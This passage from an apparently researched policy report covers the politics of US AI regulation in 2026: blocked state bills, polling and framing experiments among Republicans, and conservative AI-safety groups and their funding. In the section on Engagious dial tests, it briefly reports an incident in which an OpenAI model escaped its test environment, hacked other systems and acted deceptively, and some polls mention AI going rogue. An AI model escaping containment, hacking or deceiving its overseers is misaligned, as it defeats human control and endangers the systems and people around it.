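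In Florida and Utah, legislative leaders mattered more than the legislative calendar. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that people at "a choke point", such as a governor or a speaker, "get cowed and intimidated". Carson campaigns for bills like these, and Perez may have acted without being intimidated. Still, the White House did not have to persuade many people. In Utah, it wrote to one majority leader, and the bill never reached a vote that would have required other Republicans to take a side.

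After the dispute, Fiefia won his Republican primary in June, beating sitting state senator Dan McCay by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He will join the Utah Senate in January. Many things besides AI affect a primary, so the result is weak evidence that voters liked his bill. Other Republican legislators may find it more useful as evidence that they can defy the White House on AI and keep their careers. Fiefia said in March that he expected the debate to return in 2027, perhaps with a stronger bill.

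## What surveys and experiments show about wording and party labels

Republican voters are more willing to regulate AI than the officials who stopped the bills in Utah and Florida. Pollsters with quite different interests all found this before Trump's "hoax" posts of September 2026, but their estimates vary widely, partly because they asked their questions in different ways. Experiments are needed to show whether different wording or a party's endorsement would change people's minds, and there is little direct experimental evidence on AI policy.

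### What Republican voters told pollsters

In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no stake in AI bills, asked 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats answered "too little." When the center asked again in June and July, the figures were 58% and 80% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each survey included only about 510 Republicans, so the five-point rise among them could be chance. Still, the figures give no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation or that the parties were moving apart.

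In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), published in May, only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. Those are very different policies, and a company could easily accept the second.

The largest of these surveys came from the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people in a national sample and in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. About 80% nationwide wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, and 62% thought states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI. The institute tried to word its questions neutrally, and some respondents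 complained that the survey favored the industry. But the institute also chose the topics, and a question about harm to children is likely to draw support for liability even when it is worded neutrally.

Groups that campaign for AI safeguards report larger majorities. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% of 750 Republican voters wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. Democrats and Republicans were two to six points apart on its main safety questions. The wording probably increased support for the standards, because the institute described them as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative put all the responsibility on users.

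### How the question changes the answer

In early June 2026, a poll for the news service The Center Square found that 45% of registered voters thought there was too little government regulation of AI, Columbia Gorge News reported. A few weeks later, Annenberg's figure for all adults was 68%. Part of the gap comes from people without an opinion. About a fifth of the Center Square's respondents gave none of the three main answers, compared with 1% of Annenberg's. Excluding them raises the Center Square figure to 56%. The remaining 12 points may come from the different samples, or from some people disliking "government regulation" while thinking the government has done little.

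Mentioning China can change the answer more, depending on how the pollster brings it up. When Fox News asked about AI regulation on its own in May 2026, nearly 8 in 10 registered voters called it urgent. A December 2025 Fox News poll had offered a choice between a careful approach to managing AI's risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 chose the careful approach, so mentioning China seems to have done little to reduce support for caution.

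POLITICO asked Trump voters whether they would put safe, well-regulated AI first even if China then developed faster, or put beating China first even if that meant fewer safeguards. Among those who did not identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 54% chose safety. MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%. MAGA voters probably have more influence in Republican primaries, so their even split matters more to many Republican members of Congress.

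Other pollsters have also found that mentioning a drawback of regulation weakens support but usually does not reverse it. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reported in March 2025 that voters preferred strict rules, even if they slowed innovation, by 62% to 20%. Its *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reported in April 2026 that a majority still wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead over China, though Republicans were more opposed than Democrats. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 66% of Republicans wanted to limit rapid AI development. The threat of China taking the lead weakened support for limits, but still only a minority favored rapid development.

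Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternative offered as on the argument made for it. The AI Policy Institute asked the same people twice about banning a local data center. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data center built under no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

Both sides of the preemption debate can cite accurate polls. POLITICO found that 59% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to set AI rules and only 24% wanted to leave them to the states, which seems to support Ted Cruz's position. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating AI. Both results can be true because a voter can want Washington to take the lead and also want states to act until it does, as half of the institute's respondents did.

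Some polls mention politicians or parties in their questions. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, mentioned Trump's order against state AI laws before asking about them. Respondents said, by 57% to 24%, that states should be able to pass such laws. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, told respondents that Republicans wanted to put preemption in the defense bill and that Democrats opposed it. Someone who had never thought about state AI laws could answer by siding with a party.

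*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025), from CISSM at the University of Maryland, described survey respondents as receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation. Majorities in both parties still favored all five domestic proposals in the survey.

### Why these majorities put little pressure on Congress

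The Rainey Center's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reported that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan on AI regulation and jobs. Respondents can easily say that AI regulation matters when the pollster mentions no other issue, and they would probably say the same about roads, for example.

Toscano and Stone did compare AI with other worries by asking parents what concerned them about their children's future. AI's effect on job prospects was named by 38%, which is high for a concern that hardly existed before ChatGPT, but more parents worried about health (51%), crime (50%) and education (47%). This question didn't ask parents to choose between candidates, either.

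A member of Congress has to estimate how many people will vote differently because of AI. Suppose 58 of every 100 Republican voters in a district want more regulation, but only two would abandon their representative over it. By opposing regulation, the representative risks losing those two votes, but supporting it may lose as many from people who dislike regulation. Party leaders, donors and the president are always watching, and they know how each member voted.

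Voters also need to see a difference between the parties before they can reward one of them. Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", the highest share for any issue.

Data centers are closer to the kind of issue that loses politicians votes. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building them nearby rose from 49% to 61% of all adults and from 39% to 54% of Republicans. People can see a building site and know which officials approved it. The share of adults who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance.

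### How an endorsement can split the parties

Much of the worry about party labels comes from research on subjects other than AI. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students either a generous or a harsh welfare proposal and told some of them which party supported it. Liberals preferred the generous plan and conservatives the harsh one when no party was named, but students who knew their party's position tended to follow it, even when it went against that preference. They generally denied that the party had influenced them.

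In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope relied on Trump's habit of taking both sides of an issue. They told some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one, while a control group heard nothing about him. On average, Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump held. The effect was strongest among people who knew little about politics and among strong Republicans.

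People do not always follow their party. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* cites a 2015 study by Kevin Mullinix, who found that party cues can have little effect, depending on how important the issue is and how polarized the parties are. If people resist cues mainly on issues they care about, opinion on AI safety is vulnerable to party cues, because the issue is new and most voters have not had to think about it.

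A party cue can widen the gap between Republicans and Democrats without changing total support. In a hypothetical group of 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats, 300 Republicans (60%) and 350 Democrats (70%) support a testing law, so total support is 65%. A Democratic president then endorses the law, and 75 Republican supporters turn against it while 75 Democratic opponents come to support it. Total support is still 65%, but it is now 45% among Republicans and 85% among Democrats. The gap between the parties has grown from 10 points to 40, and the law no longer has majority support among Republicans.

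The shifts cancel exactly here because the parties are the same size and move equally far. Real shifts would rarely cancel exactly, but the example shows why a poll without a party breakdown is of little use for estimating support among Republican senators. An experiment that reports only the average effect of an endorsement could likewise show no effect even if the parties moved apart.

### Party cues on AI

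*How new issues become polarized* combined a survey of legislators with case studies from the early years of AI policy. It found broad support in both parties, even for some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this to AI being too new to have party positions, a settled definition of the problem or fixed alliances. This is consistent with Hatz and colleagues' survey of local officials before Biden's order, but neither study randomly assigned participants to be told a party's position.

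There is some evidence that Trump's enthusiasm for AI has influenced his voters. Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026). By May 2026, in the same series of polls, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats (Axios, 2026). Axios suggested that Trump's support might be reassuring his party, but also noted that younger voters, who lean left, fear for entry-level jobs. Republicans who liked AI better did not clearly want less regulation, since their demand for it held steady or rose in Annenberg's surveys over the spring and summer.

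Democrats may also be responding to who holds power. By February 2026, they had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Some Democrats may want strict rules but not trust Trump's officials to write them.

ARI's poll of Republicans shows how supporters of regulation want to use party cues. ARI told respondents that Trump was considering a plan for the government to test advanced systems before release, and 76% supported the plan. It also asked them to choose between statements by two members of Trump's team. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe" beat David Sacks's "let the private sector cook" by 71% to 12%. A Republican could agree with Bessent without feeling disloyal to the president, which would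 not be true of agreeing with a quote from Biden.

It is hard to tell whether Trump's name raised support. Support was 76% when ARI mentioned him, while 59% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents backed national-security testing of the most capable models, the lowest of eight results on federal oversight. But even more of ARI's respondents, 85%, supported independent audits in a question that did not mention Trump. The polls also differed in their samples, wording and answer choices. A pollster could cheaply test the effect of his name by mentioning Trump to a random half of respondents and asking the other half the same question without him.

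Toscano and Stone came closer to such a test by describing a hypothetical candidate for the respondent's district and randomly varying the candidate's party and position. The candidate supported liability for AI companies that harm children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants serving data centers. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

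Trump and Harris voters both favored candidates who supported liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, both groups reacted very badly to Republican candidates who supported preemption. Republican candidates who supported it in other states did not face such a reaction. This is awkward for the Republican leaders who have tried to pass preemption, because many Republicans in Congress come from safe Republican states.

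Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor judges of how they will vote. Their results also rest on small groups, averaging about 170 people each, because the sample was divided by six candidates, three kinds of state and two political camps. The experiment varied the candidate's party, but not whether a party or its leader had endorsed the policy. It therefore shows that Republican voters can dislike a Republican's position on AI, but not what they would think of that position if Trump endorsed it.

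### Experiments on reasons for regulating AI

The best-documented experiment on AI risk messages tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three studies in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except 1,500 in Britain. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, and each group saw only one kind: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or good news about AI. A control group read no headlines.

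Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by a modest 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Evidence of an effect on a ten-point scale was weak. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the larger third study did not reproduce that result.

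Those findings should ease the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists", at least over public attention, because voters can evidently worry about both groups' concerns. The two groups may still compete in Congress, where floor time is limited and a bill about bioweapons can displace one about hiring software.

The headlines changed beliefs about AI, which is different from changing support for a law. The main results are averages across all participants, so they do not show whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. Participants everywhere were more likely to expect immediate harms than existential ones. That is a reason to start with harms people recognize, but it does not show that doing so wins their support for rules on frontier models.

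Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. Opponents of AI safety rules can use framing too, and they have more good news about the technology to draw on.

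### Arguing from the other side's values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy by appealing to the audience's values. In a 2015 paper, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported that conservatives became more supportive of same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were "proud and patriotic Americans", an appeal to loyalty instead of equality. For AI, the same approach would mean telling a religious conservative that testing protects human dignity, without mentioning fairness.

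Later results are mixed. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested five moral frames for climate messages on 715 American adults. Matching the frame to a reader's values did not increase support for climate policy or make the message seem more effective, but a mismatched frame made it seem less effective. If AI messages work the same way, appealing to patriotism would not increase conservatives' support for regulation, but appealing to equity may make the message seem less effective to them.

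Reframing can also put off people who already agree. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* described experiments that put political causes into different moral terms. Liberals were much more willing to support a message against separating migrant families when it appealed to individual welfare and rights than when it appealed to values such as loyalty and authority. Conservatives read a message about border control, and the moral language made little difference to them. A coalition that rewrote all its material for conservatives could therefore lose some of its left wing without gaining much conservative support.

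Reframing an issue may do more to win conservatives' trust than softening the wording. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, showed 179 Republicans ten opinion headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC. A language model had replaced the emotive words in some of them with milder synonyms. This had no effect on readers' trust in the headlines or their willingness to consider the opinion. In a second experiment, the model reframed the issue in each headline, and conservatives' trust and willingness rose. Liberals did not react against the new versions, which is more encouraging than the result PsyPost reported.

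None of those headlines was about an AI bill, but the distinction is useful. A synonym such as Fiefia's "public safety plan" is unlikely to win over anyone who objects to the duty itself, but his chapter on children gave people a new reason to support the bill.

Feroz and Kunst also asked language models to play the Republican readers. The simulated readers responded strongly to the milder synonyms that had not moved the real ones, so campaigners who test slogans on simulated voters could easily get misleading results.

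### The vocabularies of left and right

Biden's order and its defenders talked about safety, bias and equity, and many AI safety advocates also talk about existential risk. Republicans who want AI regulated are more likely to mention children, family, human dignity, sovereignty, Big Tech and China. These are only partly different words for the same concerns, since a law against chatbots that harm children would do little about bioweapons, but advisers often treat them as if they were.

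Surveys give some support to separating safety from bias. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans what they wanted from the systems that moderate AI's answers. In both countries, accuracy and safety had more support than correcting bias. The researchers had expected Republicans to accept safety and oppose bias correction, but American opinions were fairly uniform overall. The questions were about AI's answers, not laws, so the results don't show whether to remove the word "equity" from a bill.

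In an AI Policy Institute poll, 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and Republicans in ARI's survey liked Bessent's promise to keep things "safe". Safe to Say, an anonymous messaging guide, nevertheless recommends avoiding "AI safety" as a label because it is becoming partisan, and talking about "standards" instead. That may be good advice in a Republican Senate office, but if the word "safety" has become partisan, it has probably done so among people who work on AI policy.

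Toscano and Stone's results suggest that talk of catastrophe, the language advisers most often want to drop, repels fewer voters than one might think. About 70% of respondents supported major financial penalties for AI companies if a chatbot talked a depressed teenager into suicide, and nearly identical shares supported them if AI gave instructions to a terrorist or went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support in the five Republican-leaning states was generally higher than the national average.

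People may want to punish a company after such a disaster but doubt that one could happen. The consulting firm Engagious found that this doubt was the main obstacle among conservatives. It held dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August. The first script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives.

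In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked other systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and children, then describing the incident, and only then raising catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it.

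These groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole result. Its summary does not name a sponsor, but Engagious was plainly looking for a persuasive case for regulation. The result is best treated as a promising hypothesis. The firm also changed both the evidence and the people whose word listeners had to trust, and experiments on messengers can separate those two effects.

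| Vocabulary | Closest evidence | What remains advisers' belief |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | More popular than correcting bias (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch) | That "standards" would do better with Republicans |
| Bias, equity | Less popular than safety in the same survey | That removing these words from a bill would win Republican votes |
| Existential risk | Headlines modestly raised belief in it (Hoes and Gilardi) | That mentioning it lowers Republican support for a law |
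| Children | Liability for harming them helped candidates of both parties (Toscano and Stone) | That concern for children carries over to rules on frontier models |
| Family, human dignity | "Dehumanizing" did better than "making people dumber" in focus groups (Engagious) | That these terms persuade more conservatives than "safety" does |
| Sovereignty | Red-state voters disliked candidates who would limit state laws (Toscano and Stone) | That the word itself adds anything |
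| Big Tech | 82% of Republicans would not let such companies police themselves (ARI) | That naming the companies raises support for testing |
| China | MAGA voters split evenly when safety might help China (POLITICO) | That presenting safety rules as a way to beat China reverses this |

The missing experiment would describe the same AI testing bill to everyone, but randomly vary its stated purpose (protecting children, guarding against China or preventing catastrophe) and its endorser (Trump, Democrats or nobody), then report the results for each party. It would need several thousand people, because splitting a normal poll of 1,000 across nine versions and two parties leaves about 55 people in each group.

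Even a well-chosen reason for a bill may matter less than what the bill does. Engagious found that conservatives would grudgingly accept regulation. They were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. They supported measures such as federal testing, incident reporting and a kill switch whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

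## Conservative spokespeople for AI safety

Most Republican voters want AI regulated, but many conservatives distrust the researchers and donors who have campaigned longest for regulation. From late 2025, AI safety groups tried to overcome this distrust by having conservatives make the case. They recruited well-known figures on the right to sign public statements and helped set up a new organization to rally conservatives worried about AI.

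### Three public statements

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that companies could build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) led with two signers, Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, also signed. So did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatures.

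The sentence did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, which agency would enforce the ban or what would happen to a company that broke it, so signers did not have to agree on these points. The computer scientist Stuart Russell signed but described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to the institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). He thought it only required adequate safety measures.

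In January 2026 the institute gathered about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge article reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, describes conservative academics and church leaders sitting beside union officials. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that the organizers released on March 4. Its endorsers again wanted superintelligence prohibited. They also wanted an off switch for powerful systems, independent review before companies develop highly autonomous ones, tests of whether chatbots make users suicidal, legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

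The endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America on one side, and the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies on the other. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, and Ralph Nader joined them. Michael Toscano accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families", according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026).

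None of the 33 principles deals with racial discrimination, competition with China or whether federal law should override state laws, the subjects that had split earlier coalitions. Even so, one endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, noted in its endorsement that some of the liability provisions would need more work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that not all the new allies shared the safety movement's worst fears. The announcements of the two documents named clergy, actors, scientists and broadcasters among the supporters, but no sitting member of Congress.

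The May 2026 letter was different because it went to Trump, who could grant the signers' request. Humans First, a conservative group, sent it on May 15, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. Axios reported it on May 18 in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). The signers wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before deployment. They compared such models to nuclear materials and aircraft, and warned that AI could soon help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure. They also attacked "unelected elites", language that the safety movement's researchers would probably have avoided.

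Some of Trump's most loyal supporters were asking him for stricter control of frontier AI than Biden's reporting rules, which he had repealed.

About three dozen of the signers were church leaders. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, several others already worked on AI policy, including Toscano, Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI. The letter is better evidence that these groups could find pastors and activists willing to sign than that 60 Trump allies independently reached the same conclusion.

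### The groups and their money

Humans First started out as a coalition of left and right. Joe Allen began discussing it with leaders of the Center for AI Safety in the summer of 2025, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He wanted a movement that could include both Bannon's audience and disaffected liberals. Two people from the center incorporated the group in January 2026. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organizer who had founded several pro-Trump groups, led its right wing, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, led its left.

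The two wings stayed together in public for about a month. In April Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the left and right worked in completely different ways and that "our lexicon is different". She talks mostly about children manipulated by chatbots, and about technology companies that she says have "bought off everybody in Washington DC". The Center for AI Safety lent Humans First the money to start. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. It is unclear whether the group has other funders.

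Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organizer, runs the Alliance for Secure AI and had recommended Kremer to Humans First. He told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave humans a special place that nothing should take from them, so their objection to AI is about "man's place in the cosmos". His colleague Peyton Hornberger divides AI skeptics' concerns into immediate harms, such as chatbots that worsen mental health crises, and long-term or existential threats. The Alliance's funding is less well documented than the other groups'.

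The Institute for Family Studies is older and works mostly on marriage and children. In early 2025 it sent the administration *5 Pro-Family Proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan*, which included a presidential council on technology and the family. The Future of Life Institute's grant page *Institute for Family Studies* (2026) records $550,000 for a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project. Grantable's *The Institute for Family Studies*, which compiles tax filings, lists $1.1 million in grants from 11 other funders between 2020 and 2024. Such compilations miss individual donors, but an AI safety group has clearly become one of the institute's larger supporters. This is a reason for some caution about Toscano and Stone's survey, although pollsters with no such donor also found that Republicans want more regulation.

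The AI Policy Network lobbies both parties and does the least to put its concerns in conservative terms. Its chief lobbyist, Mark Beall, was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When he signed the October statement, he warned that superintelligence without safeguards would be "power without moral restraint". The network's lobbying filings mention extreme risks from "uncontrolled superintelligence", and it has reported $130,000 in work by the lobbying firm Skyline Capitol, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. A U.S. Senate filing lists Chris Stewart, a Republican congressman from Utah until 2023, as a lobbyist on the same subject.

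The AI Policy Network has asked for donations on Manifund, a funding site popular with effective altruists, and said it would spend about 65% of the money on core staff. The AI Policy Institute, which has promoted Beall's writing, also raises money there and gave its base budget for 2026 as $3.87 million.

### The astroturf charge

The effective altruism movement encourages people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. Some of its members concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best ways to do so. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz has paid for much of this work through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks calls the network of donors and advocates a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

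In March 2026 Sacks shared *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an essay in The Dossier by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel. Schachtel accused effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement, or "astroturf", and recruiting Allen to make it look conservative. Sacks called Humans First "a censorship power play" in a post with more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, in the conservative Daily Wire, added that the group organized its protests through Action Network, a platform for progressive causes.

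Schachtel was right about where Humans First came from. According to Transformer, people from the Center for AI Safety set it up, and Open Philanthropy had given the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Open Philanthropy as the center's majority supporter.

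Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that Moskovitz had not donated to the center for several years, and that the group was already separate when she joined. "I'm not for sale," she told the Washington Examiner. Her denial did not cover the group's outstanding debt to an organization he had helped to fund. Allen told NBC News that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged", and the center said that "the less influence" effective altruism had on AI safety, the better.

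But the source of the first loan does not show that the conservatives involved are insincere. Allen had published a book attacking transhumanism before he met the center's leaders. Since April, Humans First has adopted causes that effective altruists are unlikely to have chosen for it. It has organized protests against data centers, and its October platform combined export controls with visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*), even though many AI safety researchers in the United States are immigrants.

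Another conservative group, the Bull Moose Project, put the network's spending at $5.9 billion over six years and said the network had hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". Only $611 million of that total went to candidates, dark-money groups and AI safety organizations, according to a newspaper report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The article adds that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with a group that Trump's former chief of staff oversees.

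Transformer concluded that the accusation still played a significant part in the decision to drop the left wing of Humans First, since Trump distrusts groups that are friendly with Democrats. Allen then left the group because he wanted it to stay nonpartisan. The rebranding did not satisfy the critics.

Choosing Kremer also raised concerns on the left. She had helped obtain the permit for Trump's rally on January 6, 2021, shortly before his supporters attacked the Capitol. When residents of Kenilworth, New Jersey, planned a data center protest with Humans First, some progressives wrote to a local organizer, Renee Spaziani, to ask what else the group stood for. Spaziani had not known about Kremer's role in the rally. More than 30 people still came to the protest, despite wildfire smoke and heavy rain, but they came to oppose the data center, and most of them knew little about Humans First.

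### What Trump did after the letter

Trump's officials had already been negotiating an AI order for weeks when the May letter arrived, according to Fortune (2026). An article on the Institute for Family Studies website cited reports that Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had been pushing for safeguards. Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). But Axios reported that even the officials who wanted testing had backed away from requiring government approval.

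On May 21, three days after the letter became public, Trump called off signing the order at the last minute. Fortune reported that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had pressed him to do so. On June 2 he signed a pared-back version, which called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported critics' warnings that the order would offer only performative reassurance. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reported that Kremer claimed it as a win.

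The administration soon went further than its own order. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, described the result as licensing in practice. After seeing Anthropic's best models withdrawn for 19 days, other companies will probably want the government's agreement before they release their own, even if the framework is formally voluntary.

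This is close to the approval that the signers wanted, but it lacks the safeguards a licensing law could provide. Congress could set out the tests a model must pass and let a company challenge a denial in court. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, The Information reported, so outsiders could not check what officials tested for or whether they treated companies equally.

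The letter probably caused little of this. Officials had already been negotiating the order for weeks, so the letter cannot have started it. After May 18 the order moved away from mandatory approval, when it should have moved toward it if Trump had been responding to the letter. The letter's effect on the export controls is harder to judge. The signers had complained that some companies were willing to sell their best systems to countries with different values, but there is no public sign that this influenced the Commerce Department.

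A smaller effect is plausible. Officials like Bessent could use the letter to show Trump that some of his supporters favored testing. They could also cite a Future of Life Institute poll, published the day after he called off the signing, in which 79% of Republican voters supported government tests before release.

### Experiments on conservative speakers

Donors are still paying for conservative outreach. In July 2026, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to build support among Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The best evidence on whether such projects work comes from climate change, an issue Republicans had long associated with Democrats.

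In *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021), Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested a month of online advertisements in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers were people conservatives might trust, including former Republican congressman Bob Inglis, a retired Air Force general, and the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe. The researchers surveyed 1,600 people and found that the campaign increased, by several percentage points, Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful.

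That is a respectable result for advertisements that people saw in ordinary life and could ignore. But the experiment tested the campaign as a whole, and nobody heard the same words from a liberal, so the arguments may have mattered more than the speakers. The main results also concern beliefs about the climate, which a voter can hold without supporting a carbon tax.

In *Correcting misinformation about climate change* (2018), Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs gave people accurate information about the scientific consensus and attributed it to different partisan sources. The information was most persuasive when attributed to Republicans, who were speaking against their party's interest. This supports the idea behind the May letter, because Kremer gains nothing obvious within her party by criticizing Trump's AI policy.

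A trusted speaker can also lose that trust. For *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), Nan Li and colleagues surveyed more than 2,700 Americans before and after Pope Francis published his 2015 encyclical on the environment. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical did not become more worried about climate change, and they tended to think the pope less credible on the subject. The pastors who signed the May letter could meet the same reaction. The astroturf charge makes that more likely by giving conservatives a reason to doubt the pastors without considering their argument.

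Democratic voices may affect Republican opinion as much as conservative ones do. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula linked the growth of Republican climate skepticism to news coverage of Democratic politicians, whose support for climate action put Republicans off. A conservative campaign on AI cannot control how often its audience also sees Bernie Sanders calling for a ban.

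Nobody appears to have published an AI experiment that changes the speaker and keeps the words the same. ARI's contest between Bessent and Sacks changed both, as did the Engagious dial tests.

The climate results may also overstate how much conservative speakers can change Republicans' minds about AI. Climate campaigners had to convince Republicans that there was a problem, but most Republican voters already think the government has done too little about AI, so fewer of them are left to persuade. Bannon and Kremer may be more useful for getting people who already agree to call their senators.

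### From voters to legislators

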